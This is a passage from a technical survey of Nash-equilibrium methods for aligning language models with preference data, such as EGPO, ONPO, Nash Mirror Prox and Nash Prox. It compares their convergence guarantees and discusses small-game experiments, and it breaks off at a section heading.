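The first line is an ordinary mirror descent update. The second repeats the update from π_t, with the trial policy as the opponent.

The earlier rock-paper-scissors example shows the effect even without a penalty. From (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with η = 1, the trial step gives (0.498, 0.282, 0.220). Rock tied with the starting policy, but it beats the trial policy only 46.9% of the time because paper has become more common. Updating the starting policy again, this time with the win probabilities against the trial policy, gives (0.486, 0.288, 0.225). The divergence from equilibrium falls from 0.0566 to 0.0530, whereas the plain update raised it to 0.0605.

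Zhou and colleagues prove that, with a penalty, T updates reduce the divergence from the regularized equilibrium to at most (1 − ητ)^T times its starting value. Their theorem requires a step size η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1), where n is the number of possible responses. At τ = 0.1 with three responses, reducing the divergence from 5 to 0.1 takes about 280 updates, compared with about 400 for magnetic mirror descent. With a thousand responses, their method needs about 78,000. A language model has so many possible responses that the largest step size the theorem allows is practically zero.

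This dependence on n is avoidable. It arises because the proof bounds the effect of a policy change by the sum of a row in the table of win probabilities, although the largest entry would be enough. Using the largest entry replaces n with 1 in the step-size condition, and the same reduction then takes about 120 updates for any number of responses.

EGPO can also approximate the original equilibrium if τ is small and the reference policy is uniform. To guarantee a duality gap of ε, Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log n), and the number of updates required is then proportional to 1/(ηε), up to logarithmic factors. For three responses and an exploitability of 0.05, this comes to about 3,000 updates, or about 1,000 with the larger step size. The corresponding guarantee for magnetic mirror descent required about 13,000. But a uniform reference policy makes little sense for a language model, because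 it would produce random strings of tokens.

Noise in the estimated win probabilities doesn't slow convergence, but it adds a constant to the bound. The constant is 4σ² log(3n)/τ, where σ² measures the noise in each estimate. If each estimate comes from a single comparison, σ² can be as high as 1/4. With n = 3 responses and τ = 0.1, the constant is then about 22, which is too large for the bound to be informative. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 220 comparisons per response in every half-step.

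Zhou and colleagues carry out the updates by gradient descent on a form of the online IPO loss. The loss uses pairs drawn uniformly from all possible responses and compares each member with a response from the opponent. Uniform sampling makes a gradient step on the logits identical to the exact update. In practice it would produce useless random text, so they sample from the current model with its token probabilities flattened and only the ten most likely tokens allowed. The equivalence is then no longer exact.

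### Two other look-ahead methods for the regularized game

The May 2025 version of the paper by Tiapkin and colleagues, which they have since rewritten around a different method, introduced Nash Mirror Prox. It also takes a trial step and then a real one from the same starting point, but each step keeps the KL penalty in its objective:

π_{t+1/2} maximizes P(π ≻ π_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

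π_{t+1} maximizes P(π ≻ π_{t+1/2}) − τ KL(π, μ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_t)

The penalty on the distance from π_t can be weak because the trial step has removed most of the delay. With η = 2, each pair of steps divides the bound on the divergence by 1 + 2τ, regardless of the number of responses. At τ = 0.1, reducing the bound from 5 to 0.1 takes 22 pairs.

In the June 2026 method of Koriyama and Liang, the look-ahead goes all the way to the opponent's best regularized reply:

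ν_t(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π_t)/τ)

π_{t+1} maximizes P(π ≻ ν_t) − τ KL(π, μ) − (c²/τ) KL(π, π_t)

Here c, from their convergence rate, measures how far the preferences are from being explainable by one score per response. Nash Mirror Prox's guarantee depends only on the largest possible win margin, not on c.

Koriyama and Liang show how to estimate c from triples of responses. For each triple, they add the margins by which the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, counting losses as negative. If Δ is the largest absolute total over all triples, c lies between Δ/3 and Δ, and with only three responses it equals Δ/3. In the cycle that Liu and colleagues constructed, the margins are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, so c is about 0.37. When there are many responses, sampling triples gives only a lower bound on Δ, because the triple with the largest absolute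 total may be rare.

When preferences are close to transitive, c can be tiny. For example, if three responses fit Bradley-Terry with scores −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the largest win margin is 0.23, but c is only 0.0046. At τ = 0.1, the method then needs no pull towards the current policy, and each round shrinks the total variation distance from the regularized equilibrium by a factor of at least (τ/c)², or about 470.

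### Reusing the previous comparisons

The trial steps above require a second round of comparisons. Zhang, Yu and colleagues, in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, avoid this by predicting that the next opponent will resemble the last one. Their algorithm, ONPO, keeps an auxiliary policy π'_t alongside the main one:

π_t(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_{t−1}))

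π'_{t+1}(y) ∝ π'_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

The first line acts on the prediction, and the second replaces the prediction with the win probabilities that training actually observed. Combining the two lines removes the auxiliary policy:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η [2P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y ≻ π_{t−1})])

The bracket equals the latest win probability plus its latest change, which is a forecast of the next win probability. This is the optimistic multiplicative weights update that Chen and colleagues analyse. Their comparison lists ONPO and optimistic multiplicative weights separately, with a slower guarantee for ONPO, but the two differ only in how a neural network carries out the update. Theorems about one therefore apply to exact updates of the other.

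For the average policy, optimism improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T. Regret grows only when the opponent changes unpredictably, and in self-play the opponent is the learner itself, which moves a short distance per update. The reduction in regret from moving slowly cancels the increase from prediction errors.

Zhang and colleagues print the bound on the duality gap as 4√D/T, where D is the largest divergence of any policy from the starting policy. This cannot be right when D is large. Suppose one of two responses always beats the other, and the starting model gives the better one a probability of e^(−100), so D is 100. With the prescribed step size of 1/2, the log-odds of the better response rise by 1/4 per update. After 200 updates the average policy still almost never produces it, so the duality gap is close to 1, while the printed bound is 0.2. The standard regret argument gives 4D/T, which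 keeps the 1/T rate. Under this bound, in the earlier example of a 100-token answer with K = 100, limiting that rival's win rate to 55% takes 4,000 updates, compared with 20,000 under the bound for plain multiplicative weights.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the last policy converges to the original game's equilibrium at a linear rate if the Nash policy is unique and η ≤ 1/8. Chen and colleagues assume a full-support equilibrium exists instead of assuming uniqueness. They prove linear convergence after a finite burn-in phase for any η below 1.

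The burn-in phase exists because the policy can spend a long time near a false equilibrium. It may concentrate on a few responses that are balanced among themselves, while a response it almost never gives beats the mixture. That response's probability grows exponentially, but possibly from a minute starting value. With a starting probability of e^(−100), a winning margin of 0.02 and η = 0.5, the response takes about 10,000 updates to become common. Chen and colleagues' main technical contribution is a bound on how long the policy takes to escape.

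### The guarantees compared

All the guarantees below assume exact updates with known win probabilities, and n is again the number of possible responses.

| Method | Game | Policy | Rate | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMAL | Original | Last | None given | Full-support equilibrium; exact solution of each regularized game |
| MPO | Original | Last | None given; linear within each regularized game | Starting policy gives every response some probability; enough inner updates |
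| ONPO | Original | Average | 1/T | No condition on the equilibrium |
| ONPO | Original | Last | Linear | Unique Nash policy |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | Original | Last | Linear after burn-in | Full-support equilibrium |
| EGPO | Regularized | Last | Factor 1 − ητ per update | η ≤ 1/(τ + 2n + 1) |
| EGPO | Original, to within ε | Last | About 1/(ηε) updates | Uniform reference policy; τ proportional to ε |
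| Nash Mirror Prox | Regularized | Last | Factor 1/(1 + 2τ) per pair of steps | η = 2 |
| Koriyama and Liang | Regularized | Last | Factor 1/(1 + (τ/c)²) per round | Known c |

Published comparisons differ from this table in places. Chen and colleagues say MPO reaches a duality gap of δ in about 1/δ² updates. Zhou and colleagues list only asymptotic convergence to the original equilibrium, which matches the theorem in the MPO paper. Both groups list ONPO's guarantee for its average policy but omit the one for its last policy.

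### What a linear rate hides

A linear rate can still require a very large number of updates. That number grows as τ shrinks in the regularized game, and in the original game it depends on features of the equilibrium that nobody knows before training.

In Chen and colleagues' theorem, these features include ε, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that training approaches, and C_P, a constant that measures how clearly a policy's departure from equilibrium shows up in the win probabilities. The burn-in bound grows as 1/(C_P⁴ε⁶), and the exponent of the later linear rate is proportional to η²ε³C_P². With everything else fixed, halving ε multiplies the burn-in bound by 64 and makes the later phase eight times slower.

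This is still much better than the 2020 analysis by Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues, which ONPO's last-iterate theorem relies on. For ten equally likely responses, the earlier burn-in bound contains a factor of 10^40, while the new one contains factors of 10^6 from ε and 100 from the number of responses. Chen and colleagues believe their own bounds are still loose.

Better analysis cannot remove every such constant. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that optimistic multiplicative weights can converge arbitrarily slowly in the last iterate, even in constant-sum games where each player has only two moves. A last-iterate rate for this algorithm that holds for all constant-sum games therefore cannot depend on the number of moves alone. The examples in the proof are not preference games, because in a preference game with two responses, either one response wins or the two tie exactly.

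Full support is a much more doubtful assumption for text, because it requires every possible response to tie exactly with the equilibrium policy. One response that loses to all others rules this out, since it would have to tie with a mixture of itself and responses that beat it. A language model gives some probability to every string of tokens, including gibberish, so such responses exist.

The assumption is fragile even when all the responses are good, because with an even number of responses, a full-support equilibrium exists only by coincidence. With four responses, if m12 is the margin by which the first beats the second, and so on, the margins must satisfy m12·m34 − m13·m24 + m14·m23 = 0. A small change in the preferences will usually break this equation.

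Uniqueness of the Nash policy is more plausible. It fails if two phrasings of an answer win equally often against everything, because a Nash policy can then split their joint probability in any way. But each update multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their total behaves like the probability of one response in a smaller game. If the Nash policy is unique once such phrasings count as one response, the total probability of each group of phrasings still converges at a linear rate. The large constants remain an obstacle, because this result comes from the analysis with the factor of 10^40.

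## What can be proved when the policy is a neural network

The convergence theorems for exact updates assume that every win probability is known, that every update is solved exactly, and that training can set each response's probability independently. More comparisons improve the estimated win probabilities, and longer training brings each update closer to its target, but neither makes a language model's response probabilities independently adjustable. They all depend on the same weights, so making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others, including responses to other prompts.

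The game is also no longer convex when the policy is a neural network. A player's regularized payoff is concave in the response probabilities, so a policy that no small change to those probabilities can improve is a best reply. But the probabilities are nonlinear functions of the network's weights, so training the weights can stall at a policy that is far from a best reply.

Suppose a model with a single weight w gives response A with probability p = σ(w) and response B otherwise, and that A beats B 90% of the time. Against an opponent that always answers B, the model wins with probability 0.5 + 0.4σ(w), which is an S-shaped curve in w that is almost flat where A is rare. A multiplicative weights update raises w by 0.4η however rare A is. A gradient step of size γ raises it by 0.4γp(1 − p), which is 250 times smaller at p = 0.001 than at p = 0.5.

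### Self-play by gradient steps

In the rewritten version of their paper, which appeared at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, Tiapkin and colleagues analyse self-play policy gradient, which updates the weights directly. The current model writes pairs of responses, the preference oracle compares them, and the weights θ move by −γg, where g estimates the gradient of

J(θ; π_t) = P(π_t ≻ π_θ) + τ KL(π_θ, μ)

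This is the model's probability of losing to its current self, plus the usual penalty. The paper's β is τ here. The gradient treats the opponent π_t as fixed. These steps match those of online IPO, so the results also apply to it.

The theorem measures progress by E, the policy's exploitability in the regularized game, and relies on three constants:

- G limits how fast the policy can change. Moving the weights by a distance s changes the response probabilities by at most G·s in total.
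- L limits how fast the gradient of J can change.
- m comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, ‖∇J‖² ≥ 2mE, which says that the gradient can be small only near the equilibrium. This condition rules out the stalling that non-convexity would otherwise allow.

If τm ≥ G² and the gradients are exact, each step of size 1/(2L) multiplies the bound on E by 1 − m/(4L), so the last iterate converges at a linear rate. With sampled comparisons, convergence is much slower and is guaranteed only with high probability. For a single prompt and one logit per response, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of ε grows as 1/ε². Under the conditions that Tiapkin and colleagues offer for more general models, it grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many comparisons. If the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition holds only approximately, some error remains however long training runs.

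### The moving best reply

E is the gap between what the best reply would achieve against the model and what the model achieves against itself. Both change after every step, so the objective is not fixed as it is in ordinary gradient descent. The proof limits the resulting drift to half the product of the distance the policy has just moved and its distance from its new best reply. The first distance is at most γG‖g‖. The KL penalty limits the second to √(2E/τ), because a policy far from its best reply must have a lot to gain by switching to it.

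With exact gradients and small steps, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition then gives

progress ≈ γ‖∇J‖², drift ≤ γ‖∇J‖² · G/(2√(τm))

When τm ≥ G², the drift undoes at most half of the progress.

Noise in the gradient also makes the policy move, which adds to the drift. In the proof, this leaves an error proportional to γ per step, whereas ordinary stochastic gradient descent has an error proportional to γ². Progress is also proportional to γ, so smaller steps reduce both equally and can't bring the error below a certain floor. The theorem removes this floor by increasing the number of comparisons at step t in proportion to t/m.

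Tiapkin and colleagues say that the growing batches are not merely a technical artefact. Their argument leaves room for doubt because it bounds the size of the drift without accounting for its sign. Gradient noise averages to zero, and over a small step the drift is nearly linear in the noise, so most of the effect should cancel over many steps. A sharper proof might work with a fixed batch size.

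They leave open whether the condition τm ≥ G² is necessary. Sokota and colleagues' theorem for magnetic mirror descent, which works directly on response probabilities, allows any positive τ if the steps are small enough. But in small experiments with networks, exploitability doesn't fall steadily when τ is small. This is weak evidence of instability, because exploitability can rise temporarily even as a policy spirals in towards an equilibrium.

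Rock-paper-scissors suggests that the condition is stricter than necessary. With one logit per move and a uniform reference policy, a linear approximation near the equilibrium shows that gradient steps converge for every τ > 0 if γ < 72τ/(1 + 12τ²). At τ = 0.1, the step size γ can be up to about 6.4. The approximation doesn't cover policies far from equilibrium or networks that share weights between responses.

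### How strong the penalty must be

With one logit per response, m is τ times the square of the smallest response probability, which could fall towards zero during training. To prevent this, Tiapkin and colleagues apply a correction after each step that raises the probability of any response that has become too rare to a small minimum, and takes the difference from a response that the policy heavily favours. The correction never increases E, because for a response this rare the reduction in KL penalty is larger than any possible loss in win probability.

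Even with the correction, their constants satisfy the condition only if τ is at least n(n + 1), where n is the number of responses. For three responses, τ must be at least 12. At τ = 12, the ratio between two responses' equilibrium probabilities can differ from its value under the reference policy by at most 9%. For a thousand responses, τ must be at least about a million.

The conditions for more general models require an even larger τ, at least √2·M²/m_F. Here M is the maximum length of the gradient of a response's log-probability, and m_F is the smallest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the policy responds to the weight changes that affect it least. The matrix's eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the gradient, which is at most M². With d weights, the smallest eigenvalue is therefore at most M²/d, so τ must be at least 1.4d.

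The theorem establishes last-iterate convergence for policies with shared weights, but only in games where there is almost nothing to learn. For a network with a billion trained weights, τ would have to exceed a billion, and the equilibrium would be indistinguishable from the reference policy.

### Proximal-point self-play and Nash Prox

To allow a weak penalty, Tiapkin and colleagues put self-play inside an outer loop that adds a second anchor. In round k, the inner loop looks for the equilibrium of a game with the payoff

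P_τ(π ≻ π') − (τ/η) KL(π, π_k) + (τ/η) KL(π', π_k)

Here π_k is the policy from the previous round. The two penalties have a combined strength of τ(1 + 1/η), so for any τ, a small enough η satisfies the stability condition in every inner game. COMAL also moves an anchor between rounds, but it has no other anchor and targets the equilibrium of the original game. This method keeps the reference policy as a fixed second anchor, so it still targets the regularized equilibrium π*.

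The outer loop satisfies

KL(π*, π_k) ≤ (1 + η/2)^(−k) KL(π*, π_0) + 2ε/τ²

where ε measures how far each inner solution is from exact. At an exact inner equilibrium, all responses have the same payoff after penalties, and ε is the square of half the remaining spread. At τ = 0.1, keeping the last term below 0.1 requires a spread of less than about 0.045. With exact inner solutions, the divergence would shrink by a factor of 1 + η per round, and the proof gives up half of η to absorb the errors.

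The outer loop removes the lower limit on τ but can require many rounds. With three responses and τ = 0.1, raising the combined penalty to 12 requires η = 1/119. Reducing the divergence fiftyfold then takes more than 900 rounds, each a training run. For a network with a billion weights, the same calculation gives more than 100 billion rounds. In the theorem's informal statement, the number of rounds grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy, which is true if η is treated as a constant.

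Nash Prox, the practical version, replaces the rounds with a target network that slowly follows the model. After each gradient step, the target's weights become

θ_target ← (1 − κ) θ_target + κθ

With κ = 0.01, the target takes about 100 steps to catch up, and these steps serve as one round of the outer loop. The loss is the online IPO loss with a stronger penalty, anchored to a geometric mixture of the reference policy and the target. Tiapkin and colleagues found it useful to reduce κ during training, so that the target moves more and more slowly.

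Nash Prox needs a third set of weights but no inner loop, and it samples only from the current model. The convergence theorem doesn't cover Nash Prox, because the method updates its target before the inner game reaches equilibrium. It also averages weights, which isn't the same as averaging policies. Experiments are needed to show whether the second anchor helps.

### Learning the game from comparisons

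Even a model that could assign any probability to each response would need data to learn which responses win. DNO's error bound contains a coefficient that grows when the training data lack responses the new policy favours. In the regularized game, exact updates can raise a response's probability to as much as e^(1/τ) times its value under the reference policy. If the data come only from the reference policy, the coefficient could therefore reach about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10^54 at τ = 0.008.

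Nan and colleagues' game for INPO shows that sampling from the current model can take far too long to find the useful responses. If a stronger model is available, one way around this problem is to add its answers, as DNO does.

Theorists measure this kind of learning by regret, the sum of the duality gaps of all the policies used in training. According to Nan and colleagues, a 2024 method by Ye and colleagues achieves regret of order √T over T rounds without the exponential dependence on 1/τ. The average gap then falls as 1/√T. But the method must fit an explicit preference model and use a minimax oracle, a subroutine that solves the estimated game.

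Nan and colleagues' own method, ENPO, needs neither. It keeps a regression loss like INPO's but collects data differently. In each round, an explorer policy looks for opponents about which the existing comparisons provide little information. Each new pair contains one response from the explorer and one from an earlier version of the model. The loss reuses all the pairs collected so far, and an extra term stabilizes training by rewarding the new policy for keeping its predecessor's recent responses likely.

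ENPO removes the exponential dependence. A variant, BENPO, achieves regret of order log T but needs additional oracles. The analysis assumes a finite set of policies that contains the exact update of every policy not already close to equilibrium. Finding the best explorer is a hard optimization problem, so the version for language models uses a substitute.

Exploration in a game has to cover bad responses as well as good ones. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which y1 always beats y2 and ties with y3, while y2 may beat y3 by a small unknown margin. An algorithm that stops sampling y2 because it always loses to y1 can never estimate how exploitable y3 is. This makes last-iterate guarantees harder to prove, because every policy along the way must be good while still sampling bad responses.

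### Learners who see only their own payoffs

The last iterate can converge more slowly than the average policy when players have little information. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) studies uncoupled learners, who observe their own results but not their opponent's moves. For these learners, the average policy's error can fall as t^(−1/2) after t rounds, but the last iterate's error can fall no faster than t^(−1/4) if the guarantee must hold with high probability. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.05 takes 400 rounds for the average policy and at least 160,000 for the last iterate.

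The proof uses a game with two moves per player. The second player's equilibrium is always a fair coin toss, while the first player's depends on an unknown quantity ε in the payoffs. When the second player tosses a fair coin, both of the first player's moves do equally well, and the results carry no information about ε. If the second player favours one move by δ, the results depend on ε only through the product δε, and detecting this takes about 1/(δε)² rounds. But the second player must also converge, so δ must shrink with the first player's error. If both are about t^(−1/4) after t rounds, detection takes roughly all of those rounds.

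If the guarantee needs to hold only on average over runs, the second player can deviate greatly in a small fraction of rounds. The best rate is then t^(−1/3).

This limit does not apply to a single model in self-play, because the training program samples and records both responses, so the result of the second player's coin toss is no longer hidden. Fiegel and colleagues note that a learner who sees both moves can estimate every entry of the payoff table directly, with an error that falls as t^(−1/2).

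Hait and colleagues prove that the last policy can converge at this faster rate with high probability. Their algorithm estimates the win probabilities and solves the estimated game with a penalty that keeps the probability of every response above zero, updating the policy less and less often. Its duality gap falls as d²/√t, where d is now the number of responses. Zhang (2026) reduces this to √(d/t), up to logarithmic factors, in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*. For a thousand responses and a gap of 0.1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons drops from 10^14 to 10^5.

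In the worst case, when the d possible responses have nothing in common, any algorithm needs roughly d/ε² comparisons to reach a gap of ε. A language model has too many possible responses for that many comparisons to be feasible, so it has to generalize from the ones it has seen. The guarantees then depend on assumptions about coverage and what the network can represent.

Zhang's algorithm also plays a running weighted average of its internal policies at each step. This average is easy to compute when each policy is a list of d probabilities, but averaging neural-network policies raises the same problem as before.

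### Solving the game at inference time

Solving the game separately for each prompt keeps it small and avoids training the model. Hosseini and colleagues' Best-of-Nash draws N responses from the reference policy, uses a preference model to compare every pair, and computes the equilibrium among them by linear programming. It then gives the user a response drawn from that equilibrium. The method needs no access to the weights, so it also works with models available only through a paid interface.

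Their less compute-intensive algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces the linear program with optimistic mirror descent and returns the average of all its policies. Each policy is a list of N probabilities, so averaging them takes almost no computation.

The bound of 3εC on the duality gap given earlier is for Best-of-Nash, and the bound for Nash Mirror Descent is 5εC. Both require N ≥ 4C log(2/ε) samples, where C is the inverse of the rarest answer's probability. With five equally likely answers, C is 5. If the preference model's error ε is 0.01, the bounds require 106 samples, mostly duplicates, and guarantee a gap of at most 0.15 for Best-of-Nash and 0.25 for Nash Mirror Descent. The required number of samples grows quickly when some answers are rare.

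Hosseini and colleagues tested both algorithms on three preference datasets. The algorithms substantially improved on the base model, and on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts for summarization, they matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model. But they need separate samples and comparisons for every prompt, and neither can return an answer that the base model didn't produce among its N attempts.

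## Experiments on small games with a known equilibrium

With ten or a hundred possible responses, a program can compute a policy's exploitability exactly. In the regularized game it is

τ log Σ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) + τ KL(π, μ) − 1/2

The sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Small games are the only setting where researchers can check directly whether training approaches an equilibrium.

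Small games also leave out much of what makes language models hard to train, so an algorithm's failure on them is more informative than its success. The experimenter knows the true preferences, so an algorithm cannot exploit a preference model's mistakes, and even rare responses appear in the samples. The experiments are quick to repeat. Tiapkin and colleagues finished 25 runs of each configuration in under five minutes, whereas one of their language-model runs took about 11 hours.

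| Experiment | Game | Policy | Measured quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 3 responses in a cycle | One probability per response | Path of the policy |
| Swamy and colleagues | 3 responses in a cycle, various margins | Network with 2 hidden layers of 128 units | Average choices over training |
| Zhou and colleagues | 10 responses with random win probabilities | One logit per response | Duality gap, regularized game |
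| Tiapkin and colleagues | Rock-paper-scissors | One logit per response | Exploitability, regularized game |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | 100 responses, preferences vary with context | 3-layer network, 128 hidden units | Exploitability, regularized game |

### Cycling and convergence with three responses

Liu and colleagues ran several methods on their three-response cycle, starting each from the same policy. They used a step size of η = 0.3, with a penalty of τ = 0.1 for INPO and COMAL. Some runs used exact win probabilities, and others used enough sampled comparisons that noise had little effect.

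In a linear approximation near equilibrium, each multiplicative weights update multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by 1 + η²ω², and each mirror descent update with a penalty multiplies it by (1 − ητ)² + η²ω². The quantity ω² is the sum, over all pairs of responses, of the squared winning margin times the product of the two equilibrium probabilities, and is about 0.044 here.

| Method | Predicted change in divergence | Observed behaviour |
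|---|---|---|
| Iterative IPO (multiplicative weights) | +0.4% per update | Cycles |
| SPPO | +0.4% per update | Cycles in almost the same way |
| Iterative DPO | +6% per update | Cycles between nearly deterministic policies |
| INPO | −5.5% per update, towards the regularized equilibrium | Settles away from the Nash policy |
| COMAL | −23% per round of 25 updates | Reaches the Nash policy |

One lap around the equilibrium takes about 100 updates, and the divergence grows by 0.4% per update, so it grows by almost half on each lap.

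Iterative DPO does worse because it fits Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons. When all responses win about half the time against the current policy, the fitted score differences are about four times the differences in win probability, since the logistic function has a slope of 1/4 at zero. Iterative DPO therefore behaves like multiplicative weights with a step of 1.2 instead of 0.3, and spirals outward about 16 times as fast. Liu and colleagues instead explain the cycling by arguing that each round of DPO ends at a nearly deterministic policy, and that whichever response beats this policy is preferred in the next round's data.

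COMAL works here with settings that its theorems don't cover. The step size of 0.3 exceeds the limit of 0.196 in the theorem about its inner loop, and 25 inner updates only partly solve each regularized game, so the predicted reduction per round is 23% instead of about 80%. That is still enough over 200 rounds, but the same approximation predicts an outward spiral with ten or fewer inner updates.

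This comparison did not include optimistic multiplicative weights. With η = 0.3, the approximation predicts that this method would approach the equilibrium, reducing the divergence by 0.4% per update, about the same rate at which the plain version increases it.

### Averages that hide the cycle

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on cycles with the same structure as the one produced by the three types of annotator, varying the sizes of the groups. They trained a small network for 50 million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward for each choice was its win rate against the network's last 1,000 choices.

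Averaged over training, the network's choices matched the Nash policy almost exactly for a range of group sizes. This result agrees with the theorem about the average but does not show whether the final network was near equilibrium.

The baseline learned a reward model from the policy's own choices. It typically ended with a deterministic policy, even though Swamy and colleagues updated the reward model during training and gave the policy a bonus for randomness 100 times larger than SPO's. With less frequent updates and a smaller bonus, the policy settled early on an arbitrary option. More frequent updates made training unstable.

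Multiplicative weights uses a score that tracks the current policy's win probabilities, so the collapse doesn't show that scores are useless in a cycle. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model updated often enough might find the equilibrium on average. In practice, it was hard to keep the reward model current without destabilizing training.

In a second cyclic task, the policy controlled Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The preference function compared the endpoints of two runs. A run lost to one that ended in the 45-degree slice just ahead of it, and ending farther from the starting point was better, up to a distance of 10. Nobody can compute the exact equilibrium of this task, but by symmetry it should spread the endpoints evenly over all directions and keep them away from the starting point.

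The robot's endpoints traced a circle of radius 10 over the course of training, and Swamy and colleagues report the same trend in all ten runs. They present this as agreement with the equilibrium on average. The policy was also cycling, because its favoured direction kept moving, so a policy saved at any one moment would favour some directions over others. An opponent that knew the favoured direction could aim just ahead of it.

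This experiment also matches the theorem less closely than the three-option game does. The published preference function gives both runs full credit for distance once both are past the threshold, so their win probabilities don't always sum to one.

### Control tasks without cycles

The other control tasks in Swamy and colleagues' experiments have no preference cycles, so they test how well self-play learns from comparisons more than how well it finds an equilibrium. The baseline again updated its reward model throughout training, and both methods used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm.

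In the simplest setting, the preferred run was always the one with the higher true reward. SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model baseline, even though this setting should suit a reward model, and it used about 1 million comparisons while the baseline used 2.5 million. The result fits the theorem that SPO's average converges faster when there is a clear winner, although the theorem assumes a finite set of policies and the experiments used neural networks.

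When the experimenters reversed a random fraction of the comparisons, SPO did about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages out errors as it fits many comparisons, whereas SPO used each noisy comparison directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a learned preference model might close the gap.

In the last task, the policy had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter of the run below a limit. A policy that earned reward at a constant rate could collect at most four times that limit in total. SPO consistently collected more than this by slowing down at the end, while the reward-model baseline often struggled to reach it.

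SPO's advantage over this baseline came from judging complete runs, so the gap is little evidence about the game-theoretic approach. The baseline's reward model scored each moment separately and could not represent a rule that applies only to the final quarter. A single score for the whole run could express that preference.

### Linear rates with ten responses

In the cleanest test of a predicted convergence rate, Zhou and colleagues drew each pair's win probability at random between 0 and 1 and ran exact updates with penalties of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. EGPO's duality gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as its theorem predicts.

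At τ = 0.1, the runs used a step size of 0.1, more than twice the theorem's limit of 0.047 for ten responses. They still converged, which supports the sharper condition derived earlier, which allows steps up to 0.32. With these settings, the guaranteed rate is one digit of accuracy per 230 updates. At τ = 0.001 and a step size of 0.0002, it is one digit per 11.5 million updates.

The baselines behaved differently from one another:

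- Mirror descent did about as well as EGPO at the larger penalties. Zhou and colleagues contrast this with its guarantee, which they list as applying only to the average policy. But the theorem of Sokota and colleagues does predict the result for small enough steps.
- Nash-MD converged at a linear rate but stopped at a larger duality gap. This is the bias of a fixed mixing weight. At the weight of 0.125 used here, it amounts to a penalty 14% stronger than intended.
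- Nash-MD-PG, which takes gradient steps instead, converged only with a strong penalty.
- Online IPO with pairs sampled from the current policy failed to converge linearly, even with exact gradients.

The failure of online IPO matters most for language models, because they have to sample this way. Mirror descent and EGPO used pairs drawn uniformly from all ten responses, which avoids the small gradients for rare responses. Tiapkin and colleagues prove a linear rate for this method, but by their constants it requires a penalty of at least 110 with ten responses, over a thousand times the strongest penalty in these tests.

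Zhou and colleagues also ran the methods with 100 sampled comparisons per update, and with a small network choosing among 100 responses, but they draw no written conclusions from these runs. Their noise theorem wouldn't predict much here, because at τ = 0.01 with ten responses, even using all 100 comparisons to estimate a single win probability would leave a noise term of 3.4 in the bound on the divergence.

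### Replacing the table with a network

Tiapkin and colleagues first ran online IPO, EGPO and their own Nash Prox on rock-paper-scissors without a neural network. The reference policy was lopsided, at (11/18, 1/3, 1/18), but the penalty was only τ = 0.01, so the regularized equilibrium is nearly uniform, at about (0.346, 0.317, 0.337).

EGPO and Nash Prox followed steadier paths than online IPO with both exact and sampled gradients. EGPO's look-ahead step helped most at the beginning, while Nash Prox's slowly moving anchor did better later. Exploitability still rose at times under all three methods.

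The harder game has 100 responses, and its preferences depend on a context, a random 2 × 2 matrix that stands in for a prompt. The log-odds between two responses have the same form as in the general preference model, with a vector of four numbers for each response. A single network has to produce the equilibrium for each context, so a change that helps in one can hurt in another. The penalty was again 0.01, and the reference policy was uniform.

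Nash Prox reached the lowest average exploitability over 25 runs. Exploitability rose at times with online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, and online DPO diverged. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned the learning rate of every baseline, but Nash Prox also had a schedule for moving its anchor, which they studied separately. Moving the anchor gradually worked better than replacing it at intervals. A schedule that slowed the anchor over time worked as well as the best constant speed and was less sensitive to tuning.

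EGPO's instability is the clearest sign that a guarantee for tabular policies may not hold for neural networks. Its gradient steps are no longer equivalent to the exact updates when weights are shared. The Adam optimizer used in these runs also breaks the equivalence, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

The rises in exploitability don't show that last-iterate guarantees need their stability condition, although Tiapkin and colleagues call them a direct demonstration of this. For a table with 100 responses, their constants would require a penalty of at least 10,100, about a million times the one they used, so the experiment gives no information about where stability ends.

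As found earlier for rock-paper-scissors, small enough gradient steps converge near the equilibrium no matter how weak the penalty is. The same holds for any game with exact gradients and one logit per response, because near equilibrium the game only rotates the policy while the penalty pulls it inward. This argument applies to the rock-paper-scissors runs once their shrinking steps are small enough, but not to the network.

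Online DPO's divergence has a simpler explanation: it has a different target. Fitted scores and win probabilities differ by a factor of four, so near equilibrium its penalty acts like one about a quarter as strong, or 0.0025 here. A weaker penalty makes cycling more likely, and even a stable run would end away from the equilibrium that the experiment measures. In the same paper's language-model runs, where nobody could measure exploitability, online DPO narrowly beat online IPO.

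## Language-model training runs reported by the methods' authors

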